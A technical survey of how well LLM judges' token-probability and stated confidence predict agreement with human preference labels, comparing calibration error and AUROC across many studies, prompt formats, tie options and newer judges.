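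A related problem appears in fact-checking, where a judge decides whether evidence supports a claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges a label for conflicting evidence, but they often took a side anyway. For example, a panel of three judges was given evidence on both sides of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia and still rejected it with an average confidence of 0.96. Four judges tested individually took a side on 21% to 48% of claims with conflicting evidence. When Xu asked them in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of them identified the conflict on about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly taken a side. So a judge can identify conflicting evidence when asked about it directly, yet fail to reflect it in its verdict.

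The "own answer first" prompt helps test this explanation, because a judge that follows it writes some text before the verdict without comparing the responses or naming a winner. The results for OpenAI's three models fit the explanation well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence fell on both sets, while the other two models' confidence rose on MT-Bench and fell on the PandaLM set. But the three open-weight judges' confidence rose to between 0.94 and 1.00, almost as high as with reasoning, which the explanation doesn't predict. Perhaps writing an answer makes these judges confident when only one of the responses agrees with it.

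### Does the reasoning reduce uncertainty?

Xie and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning "reduces ambiguity and uncertainty in the evaluation process". That may be true. If reasoning raised the share of runs favouring "28" from 72% to 95%, the judge really would be less uncertain. But token confidence would be 0.99 in both cases, so we couldn't use it to detect the change. We also need to know whether accuracy rises to tell whether the extra confidence is deserved, and Xie and colleagues did not measure accuracy on either set.

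Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured both in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had judges choose between two responses, with no tie option, either after a brief explanation or without one. They tested the judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known preferred response, and on MT-Bench, where they scored accuracy on the 1,132 pairs whose human labels all agreed. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the verdict, counting one label as 0 and the other as 1, so it ranges from 0 for a judge that is completely sure to 0.5 for one that is evenly split.

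| Judge and test set | Spread, reasoning first | Spread, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning first | Accuracy, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 | 68.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 | 76.2% | 63.0% |

For GPT-4o, reasoning shrank the spread by a factor of nearly ten on MT-Bench and about thirty on RewardBench, while accuracy rose by roughly a point on one benchmark and fell by roughly a point on the other. The added confidence mostly didn't reflect better accuracy. When Wang, Zhang and Choi scored GPT-4o's pairwise probabilities by squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes, it always did best without reasoning.

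Llama-3.1-8B is a different story, because reasoning raised its accuracy by 10 to 13 points. The reading by Xie and colleagues may therefore be partly right for weak judges, which need to work through a comparison before they can make it well. (Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, so a better one might have helped GPT-4o too.)

When a judge reasons first, its average confidence is a poor guide to its reliability. On the Olympics questions, which do have human labels, the six general-purpose judges had an average confidence of 0.977 but F1 scores of only 0.53 to 0.68. Prometheus2-7B had a confidence of 0.971 and the lowest F1 of the twelve judges in the test, 0.515. A user therefore can't find the best judge by picking the most confident one. Within each judge, though, accuracy tended to rise with confidence, so differences in confidence between one judge's verdicts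 can still be informative.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

All of this concerns token confidence. Xie and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison with stated and sampling confidence and got similar averages for each judge:

| Judge | Token | Stated | Sampling, 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.725 | 0.735 |
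| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.778 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.848 | 0.755 | 0.804 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.891 |

The largest gap between two methods for one judge is 0.105, between Qwen2-72B's token and sampling confidence.

Token and sampling confidence rank the six judges in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be identical). This is expected because these token figures come from the verdict-first prompt, where repeated runs mostly re-estimate the token probability. The rank correlation between token and stated confidence is lower, at 0.49. Six judges are too few to draw strong conclusions from either correlation.

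Token confidence and stated confidence can have the same average and still disagree about individual pairs. If token confidence is 0.9 on one pair and 0.6 on another, and stated confidence is the reverse, both average 0.75, but a threshold of 0.8 keeps a different pair under each method. The spread can differ too. Landesberg computed the probability that response A is better for 490 pairs, once from tokens and once by asking the judge for it. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and those two groups averaged 0.03 and 0.98. The stated probabilities in the same two ranges averaged 0.17 and 0.88.

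### Ties and graded preferences

The labels a judge can choose from also affect its confidence. A judge that must pick a winner splits its probability between two labels, and a tie option adds a third. The spreads in the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, measured as standard deviations, allow a rough comparison. With two labels, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the larger probability, and this is never smaller than 1 − p. GPT-4o's average spread of 0.114 on MT-Bench without reasoning therefore means an average confidence of at least 0.886. With a tie option, Xie and colleagues measured an average of 0.699 for GPT-4o. The answers, the prompts and the GPT-4o versions all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the tie option alone, but GPT-4o did choose it for two thirds of the pairs.

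Lower confidence does not necessarily track reliability better. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared a forced choice with a three-way choice that includes a tie and with a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". With reasoning first, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MT-Bench was 80.0% for the forced choice, 78.1% for the three-way choice and 77.1% for the five-step scale, and the forced choice also had the lowest squared error. GPT-4o was most accurate on MT-Bench with a forced choice and reasoning, but its squared error was 31% lower with the five-step scale and no reasoning.

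Judges also differ in how they use ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, gave three newer judges 4,000 comparisons in which both responses were the same text, so a tie was the only sensible verdict. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, but Nemotron-3-Nano only 42.3%. A low tie rate may therefore have nothing to do with a judge's ability to tell similar responses apart, although Xie and colleagues interpret it as a sign of that ability.

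A tie can also hide a preference. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that ties caused most of the contradictions in their pairwise tests, such as a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. They summed the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders of the answers and took the largest total as the verdict. With Llama-3.1-70B, this and their other changes cut the rate of contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of the gain may come from their baseline, which counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict flipped with the order.

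Finer scales add less detail than they seem to. Gondara and colleagues had the same judges rate 15,406 single responses, and on a scale from 0 to 100 each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five. By their measure, the ratings carried as much detail as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels. The judges were rating quality rather than stating confidence, but a stated confidence out of 100 could easily be just as coarse.

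Confidence read from the first token is unreliable when the judge doesn't start with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On those pairs, the label probabilities at the first token favored whichever response came first in the prompt. On up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge opened with one letter but chose the other after reasoning, so its first-token confidence applied to a verdict it later reversed. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge starts with a verdict token, which takes one pass through the model and no labels.

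### What is known about newer judges

Judges newer than those of 2024 can also have very high token confidence. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source documents and return its analysis and verdict as structured output (JSON). At least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the structured output, but the judge also wrote its analysis before the verdict, which could have the same effect. Three Qwen3.5 judges tended to have higher token confidence on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

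In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a Gemma model judged which of two passages better answered a search query. It was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.964 on average) as when it was right (0.979).

The best pairwise evidence from late 2026 concerns typed decision models, which, like JEV, return label probabilities and no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight on 439 questions from public preference datasets. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, started from the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Both were right 75% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.07 and 0.18, so the later training affected calibration even though accuracy was the same. Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but right 67% of the time, an ECE of 0.25. On a second set with much easier pairs, its ECE was only 0.03. Another model, Kev,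 had an ECE of 0.10 on the first set and 0.20 on the second, so a good calibration score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Irrelevant details in the prompt also moved these probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues added cues such as an invented citation, a claim that most people prefer one response, or an emotional tone. For each of the four most influential kinds of change, one of which was swapping the order of the responses, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. Sending the same prompt twice moved the probability by only 0.003. Rearranging the request without changing its text altered about 5% of verdicts.

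Nobody seems to have repeated Xie and colleagues' main experiment, which compared giving the verdict first with reasoning first, on the pairwise judges of 2026. Lukassen and colleagues also ran five language models from this year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but report calibration only for the typed models. Gondara and colleagues recorded only each judge's most likely verdict, so their results show how formats affect ties but not token confidence. The experiment may be impossible on closed models. GPT-5.4, for instance, returns log-probabilities only with its reasoning switched off, according to Qi and colleagues. An open-weight judge such as Qwen3.8-27B has no such restriction, and measuring confidence by sampling would work for all of these models.

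## Does high confidence predict agreement with human labels?

For most judges, a verdict with high token confidence is more likely to match the human label than one with low token confidence, but it is still wrong more often than its confidence suggests. In a study by Badshah and colleagues of four open-weight judges on three benchmarks, verdicts with a token confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 9% to 25% of the time. Stated confidence, which the judge reports in its answer, predicts agreement less well. For several judges, it was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

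### Accuracy at each level of confidence

The simplest test is to sort a judge's verdicts by confidence and count how many in each group match the human label. Xie and colleagues did this with 50 instructions they wrote about the 2024 Olympics, such as turning a match result into a news report or adding up diving scores. They paired answers from four small open-weight models. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a third also judged the pairs they disagreed on. Xie and colleagues removed pairs that the annotators found poor or too hard to judge, which left 220 pairs with 97% agreement between annotators. These labels are therefore much less noisy than single votes from a website.

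| Judge | Accuracy, confidence below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.625 | 0.721 | 0.986 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.364 | 0.680 | 0.981 |
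| Llama-2-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.579 | 0.973 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.978 |

Accuracy rose with confidence for all six judges, apart from one dip for GPT-4o-mini. But even in the highest confidence band, the judges got 28% to 42% of verdicts wrong.

Xie and colleagues don't give the number of verdicts in each confidence band, but the mean confidence limits how many could be below 0.8. If a share s of a judge's verdicts fell below 0.8, the mean could be at most 0.8s + (1 − s), or 1 − 0.2s. GPT-4o's mean was 0.968, so s was at most 0.16. At least 84% of its verdicts therefore had confidence of 0.8 or higher, and the same calculation gives at least 93% for GPT-4o-mini. A user who discarded everything below 0.8 would lose at most 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and almost a third of the rest would still be wrong.

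The calculation also shows that GPT-4o's verdicts in the top band were overconfident by at least 28 points, with an average confidence of at least 0.968 and an accuracy of 0.684. Llama-2-70B's were overconfident by at least 39 points.

The lower bands probably contain only a few verdicts each. An accuracy of 0.125 would fit one right verdict out of eight, and 0.571 would fit four out of seven. The lowest band is also odd, because a judge that always writes the most likely of three labels should have a confidence of at least a third, unless much of the probability is on tokens that aren't labels. Some of these verdicts may also be ties, since the study's usual prompt allows them. A tie would always count as wrong because the human labels include none.

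The steep rise in the table comes from a small minority of verdicts, and most of the others fall in a single band. These judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, which pushes token confidence towards 1. There might still be a useful difference between 0.99 and 0.9999, but five equal bands are too wide to show it.

GPT-4o also did much better on some kinds of question than others, with an F1 of 0.857 on mathematics and 0.391 on writing. In one writing example it preferred a news report that it called more thorough and engaging, although the report gave the wrong date for the match. Xie and colleagues don't break confidence down by category, so we don't know whether GPT-4o was less sure about the writing questions.

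### GPT-4 and two weaker judges in 2024

An earlier study, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), measured both token and stated confidence for three judges on AlpacaEval, a set of answers to general instructions, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. It compared the judges' verdicts with the majority preference of the human annotators and excluded pairs that people called a tie.

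| Judge and test set | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.724 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.642 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 0.760 | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.731 | 0.548 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.644 | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TL;DR | 0.667 | 0.228 | 0.211 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.618 | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.457 | 0.490 |
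| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 0.661 | 0.306 | 0.335 | 0.613 | 0.578 |

The two kinds of confidence look equally bad for GPT-4-turbo by ECE, but token confidence has the higher AUROC in five of the six rows.

Jung and colleagues conclude that judges overestimate their agreement with people, and that a judge can do this even when it is as accurate as a typical annotator. But Mistral-7B must have been too unsure of some verdicts on AlpacaEval as well as too sure of others. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.414, above its error rate of 0.382. A judge that was overconfident in every bin could not have an ECE above its error rate, since confidence can't exceed 1.

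Mistral-7B's token confidence on AlpacaEval was worse than useless, with an AUROC of 0.457. A user who kept its most confident verdicts would have ended up with slightly more errors than a user who picked at random. Reasoning helped a little. When Jung and colleagues had the judge write 20 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting probabilities, AUROC rose to 0.527 and ECE fell to 0.292, which is a small return on 20 explanations. (Their own method, Simulated Annotators, did better, with an AUROC of 0.632.)

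The below-chance result may not be stable. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) also tested a Mistral-7B judge on AlpacaEval and got an AUROC of 0.580 for token confidence. They report the same measure for two larger judges and two more sets of human preferences, including HH-RLHF, in which people compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

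| Judge | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.746 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.627 |

The dataset matters more here than the judge. Going from Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times larger, adds 0.02 to 0.09. Going from HH-RLHF to Chatbot Arena with the same judge adds 0.14 to 0.20. A developer who has seen a judge's confidence work well on chatbot votes can't assume it will work on a safety dataset.

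Jin and colleagues also plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against its confidence, using the data from Jung and colleagues and 500 more AlpacaEval examples. Agreement did not always rise from one confidence bin to the next higher one, which is a problem for any method that assumes raising the confidence threshold always reduces errors.

### How stated confidence can have a lower ECE and a useless ranking

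The largest direct comparison of the two measures is the one by Badshah and colleagues. They drew 2,000 pairs without ties from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena and showed each pair to the judge in one order. (They also tested averaging over both orders, which improved accuracy and AUROC.)

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
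| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 0.731 | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 0.757 | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 0.751 | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 0.850 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.739 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.779 | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.697 | 0.476 |
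| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-Bench | 0.783 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.706 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 0.881 | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.799 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Chatbot Arena | 0.781 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.732 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 0.755 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.741 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 0.866 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.752 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.802 | 0.138 | 0.073 | 0.735 | 0.472 |

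Stated confidence has the lower ECE in ten of the twelve rows. Its AUROC is below 0.5 in eleven rows and never above 0.502, so if anything, the judges stated slightly higher confidence in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones.

The same effect gave the imaginary judge Flat a perfect ECE. When confidence is unrelated to correctness, ECE is the average distance between the judge's stated confidence and its overall accuracy, so a judge can get a fairly low ECE by routinely stating a plausible number.

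Qwen2.5-7B seems to have stated a confidence of about 0.88 on average, whatever the benchmark. Adding the ECE of its stated confidence to its accuracy gives 0.877 on MT-Bench, 0.885 on RewardBench and 0.880 on Chatbot Arena, as we would expect if it had. The same sum for its token confidence is about 0.97 each time. Stated confidence has the better ECE because a typical value of 0.88 is closer than 0.97 to an accuracy of 0.75, but only token confidence helps to find the errors.

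A judge's stated confidence can also be too low. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B was right 88% of the time, but its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.213. Full confidence in every verdict would have given an ECE of only 0.12, so the judge must have given low scores to many correct verdicts. This may be partly because the prompt's scale puts a total guess at 0 rather than 0.5.

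Stated confidence did better in a test by Jin and colleagues. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.65, within 0.02 of the AUROC for token confidence on all four datasets. The chance-level results that Badshah and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the particular prompt or judges they used.

A poor ECE is much easier to fix than a poor ranking. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a fix for judges that score both responses. It turns the gap s between the two scores into a probability with the formula

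confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−β|s|))

and chooses β to fit human votes. With this single fitted number per judge and dataset, the average ECE was between 0.050 and 0.058 on three collections of votes. The formula keeps verdicts in the same order, so it can't raise AUROC. (Anyone who copies the method should check that the scores and the verdict agree. In 11.6% of the comparisons with a winner, the judge had given that response the lower score.)

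### A low confidence is more informative than a high one

Badshah and colleagues also report what happens when a user takes token confidence at face value and accepts every verdict at 0.9 or above. Between 81% and 97% of verdicts pass, depending on the judge and benchmark. The error rate among the rest follows from the overall accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, the judge with the most verdicts below 0.9, the results are:

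| Benchmark | Share of verdicts at 0.9 or above | Wrong at 0.9 or above | Wrong below 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 80.9% | 18.4% | about 50% |
| RewardBench | 84.5% | 9.4% | about 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | 81.5% | 14.5% | about 43% |

On MT-Bench, verdicts with confidence below 0.9 were no more accurate than chance, even at a nominal confidence of 0.8. Verdicts above 0.9 had an error rate of 18.4%, compared with 24.5% for the judge's verdicts overall, so high confidence is only a weak reason to trust this judge's verdict.

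### What an AUROC of 0.7 means for a user

Most of the AUROCs for token confidence above are between 0.55 and 0.75. To see what this means in practice, suppose a user keeps only the most confident half of a judge's verdicts.

AUROC alone doesn't determine the accuracy of the half that the user keeps. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 pairs and has an AUROC of 0.70, that accuracy could in principle be anything from 72% to 100%, depending on where the errors sit in the ranking. A reasonable estimate comes from assuming that the confidences of right and wrong verdicts, on some suitable scale, form two bell curves of equal width. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, then

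AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74, so the curves overlap heavily. For a judge with an overall accuracy of 75%, this gives:

| AUROC | Accuracy of the more confident half | Accuracy of the less confident half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 86% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 59% |
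| 0.90 | 96% | 54% |

At 0.70, the user starts with 100 verdicts, 25 of them wrong, and keeps 50, about 7 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 25% to about 14%, but about 32 of the 50 verdicts set aside were right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of having someone else judge those 50 pairs.

The estimate is close to measured results. On Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5-32B's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.732. Badshah and colleagues tuned a confidence threshold that kept 53% of the model's verdicts. The error rate was 10% among those verdicts, compared with 22% among all verdicts. The estimate from the bell curves is 11%.

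Results for groups of judges are similar. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had 17 judges vote on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the majority verdict disagreed with the human label 34% of the time. They then ranked the verdicts with five risk scores, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.70. In the half ranked safest, between 20% and 25% of verdicts still disagreed with the human label. For a score with an AUROC of 0.674, the bell curves predict an error rate of 23.1% in that half, and the measured rate was 22.9%.

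### Ties and noisy votes

Jung et al. and Badshah et al. both leave out pairs that people labeled as ties. This simplifies scoring, since the judge can only answer A or B, but it also removes the closest comparisons. Someone using a judge on new data can't filter them out the same way, because they don't know which pairs people would call ties.

Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on Auto-J, a benchmark that keeps pairs that humans labeled as ties. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 77.8% on Chatbot Arena. Jung and colleagues suggest that the tie label may explain the lower agreement, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

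Leaving out ties makes a judge look more accurate, but it can raise or lower the judge's AUROC. Suppose a judge that must pick a winner is right on 75 of 100 pairs where people preferred one answer, and has an AUROC of 0.70. If we add 25 pairs that people called ties and count the judge's verdict on each as an error, accuracy falls to 60%. Half of the 50 errors are now on ties, so the new AUROC is the average of 0.70 and the probability that the judge is more confident in a correct verdict than in a verdict on a tied pair. If the judge is equally confident in both, that probability is 0.5 and the AUROC falls to 0.60. If the judge is nearly always less confident about ties, the probability might be 0.9, which would raise the AUROC to 0.80.

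Counting these verdicts as errors is debatable, because neither choice is really wrong when two responses are equally good. One alternative is to treat a confidence near 0.5 as correct for such pairs. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fits its formula to votes with a winner, then applies it to every comparison, including near-ties. Its low ECE was measured only on comparisons where both the person and the judge picked a winner, so it doesn't show whether the confidence is right for near-ties.

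Noisy labels can also make a good confidence measure look mediocre. Suppose a judge matches the majority preference on 90% of pairs, and any single voter goes against the majority 20% of the time, at random. The judge then agrees with a single vote on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. The other 26% count as errors, but they include the 18% of all pairs on which the judge matched the majority and the voter did not. Even if the judge's confidence were high on every pair where it matched the majority and low on every other pair, its AUROC against single votes would be only 0.64.

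Label noise makes an AUROC of 0.7 look less poor, but it can't fully explain the low score. Jin and colleagues got their highest AUROCs on Chatbot Arena, which has only one vote per comparison. Real votes are probably noisiest on close pairs, where a good judge is also unsure, and this would raise the AUROC rather than lower it. Chatbot Arena may also contain more lopsided pairs, which are easy for both people and judges.

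### Evidence from newer judges

Results from late 2026 are encouraging but don't fully answer the question for the strongest models. Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 Astra, which they asked for a probability with each verdict. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%, although JEV trailed by 1.7 points across the three public benchmarks. The 3,744 items include factuality checks as well as pairs of responses, and the labels on the RewardBench pairs have mixed origins, so accuracy on these items only partly measures agreement with human preferences.

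GPT-6 was often highly confident in its wrong verdicts. Across RewardBench and JudgeBench, between 25% and 41% of its errors had a stated probability of 0.9 or more. JEV is the less accurate judge, but only 12% to 21% of its errors had a stated probability that high.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.682 for JEV's probabilities on multilingual pairwise preferences from the MENLO dataset. Token confidence had an AUROC at least as high for most of the open-weight judges in the study by Badshah and colleagues, though the datasets are too different for a close comparison. JEV's AUROC was higher, at 0.839, on a yes-or-no task with factual answers.

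A judge's stated confidence predicted agreement with human labels in a small test on fiction. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and both rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the 69 sets of stories where the judge rated its confidence 5, it agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time. When it chose 2 or 3, agreement was at chance level. With so few sets, the true rate at 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 97%, all well above chance.

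A confidence rating of 4 was less useful. At that rating, the judge's agreement with the annotators was moderate when they were unsure and at chance level when they were confident, the reverse of what one would hope for. A developer who assumed that reliability rose steadily from 1 to 5 would have trusted the 4s too much. Accepting only the 5s would have been safer for this judge.

No published test seems to measure how well confidence from GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model predicts ordinary users' preferences. Without log-probabilities, such a test would have to use stated confidence or confidence estimated from repeated samples. It would also need several votes per pair, including ties, to tell whether a disagreement comes from the judge's error or a voter's unusual taste.

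## Is stated confidence more informative than token probability?

Neither measure is more informative in general. Stated confidence usually has the lower expected calibration error (ECE), while token probability is more often better at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. Many of these comparisons are unreliable because changing the prompt can reverse the result.

### The case for each measure

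Token confidence takes almost no extra computation, since the judge computes the probabilities anyway, and it is fine-grained, whereas stated numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a number near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Entropy computed from the same models' logits, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Jung and colleagues and Badshah and colleagues likewise found near-chance AUROCs for several judges' stated confidence.

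Qi and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on checks of AI-written text at the job site Indeed. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and each check had about 476 labelled items.

| Check | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is an attribution present? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 98.7% |
| Is the attribution accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 88.1% |
| Is the skill relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 89.2% |
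| Does the text overpromise? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 96.0% |

The top row provides little evidence because the judge was 98.7% accurate and made only about six errors. The bottom row has only about 19 errors. The middle two rows have more than 50 each, and in both, token probability did better than stated confidence.

The main argument against token probability is that when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, a low probability for a label doesn't show that the judge never considered it. Xu tried to use token probabilities to find out whether a fact-checking judge had nearly chosen the label for conflicting evidence. In one attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter. The likeliest alternatives were punctuation marks and fragments of text, and the other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities of at most about 4 in 100 billion. Xu then went back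 to the usual format, in which the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, and concluded that the verdict token only copies a decision the judge has already made.

Stated confidence can vary more than token probability. Once a judge's reasoning ends with "A is slightly better", the verdict is settled, but the judge can still write 0.6 or 0.9. There is also some evidence that stated confidence draws on different information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity at the token just before its answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. This didn't change the stated confidence, although it should have if the model were simply reporting those probabilities. Activity just after the answer did affect stated confidence, which suggests that the model assesses how well its answer fits the question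 after writing it. That assessment could still be poor, so the experiment doesn't show which measure is better.

### An early success for stated confidence

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave judges a profile of a real person and asked which of two responses that person would choose. The judges also stated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. The data included PRISM, which contains people's feedback on chatbot conversations, and OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions.

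| Judge and dataset | Agreement, high certainty | Agreement, low certainty | Share with high certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, PRISM | 90.8% | 70.3% | 12% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 80.4% | 60.2% | 16% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 89.3% | 69.0% | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B, PRISM | 75.3% | 62.5% | 76% |
| Llama-3-70B, OpinionQA | 70.6% | 56.6% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, PRISM | 67.3% | 59.9% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 56.8% | 57.8% | 97% |

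(Command R+ gave a high certainty on only two OpinionQA questions.)

The threshold worked well for GPT-4 and for Command R+ on PRISM, although it kept less than a sixth of their verdicts. GPT-3.5 stated confidence above 80 for nearly all its verdicts on OpinionQA, and those verdicts were no better than the few below 80.

GPT-4's certainty also depended on how much information it had. When Dong and colleagues cut the profile down to the person's religion, its high-certainty verdicts on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those were still right, probably because one of the two responses was often better regardless of who was reading. A useful confidence measure should behave this way. But Dong and colleagues chose stated confidence based on earlier research and didn't compare it with token probability.

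### A direct comparison on 490 pairs

To compare stated confidence with token probability on pairwise judging, Landesberg sorted the 490 pairs by each measure's probability that response A was better, then checked how often A was better according to the reference labels.

| Probability that A is better | Stated, average | A won | Token, average | A won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
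| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

Stated probability was closer to A's win rate than token probability was, with an average gap of 0.12 compared with 0.27. Where token probability averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. Stated probability also better distinguished the pairs A won from those it lost. A's win rate differed by 64 points between the lowest and highest bins of stated probability, compared with 30 points for token probability.

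A's win rate doesn't rise steadily across the middle bins of either measure. A won less often when its stated probability was around 0.69 than when it was around 0.43. With token probability, the win rate rises, falls and rises again, though the middle bins probably hold few pairs, because most token probabilities were near 0 or 1. The averages of 0.12 and 0.27 weight every bin equally, so they aren't ordinary ECEs. Weighting by bin size would probably make token probability look worse, since its crowded outer bins have gaps of 0.29 and 0.37.

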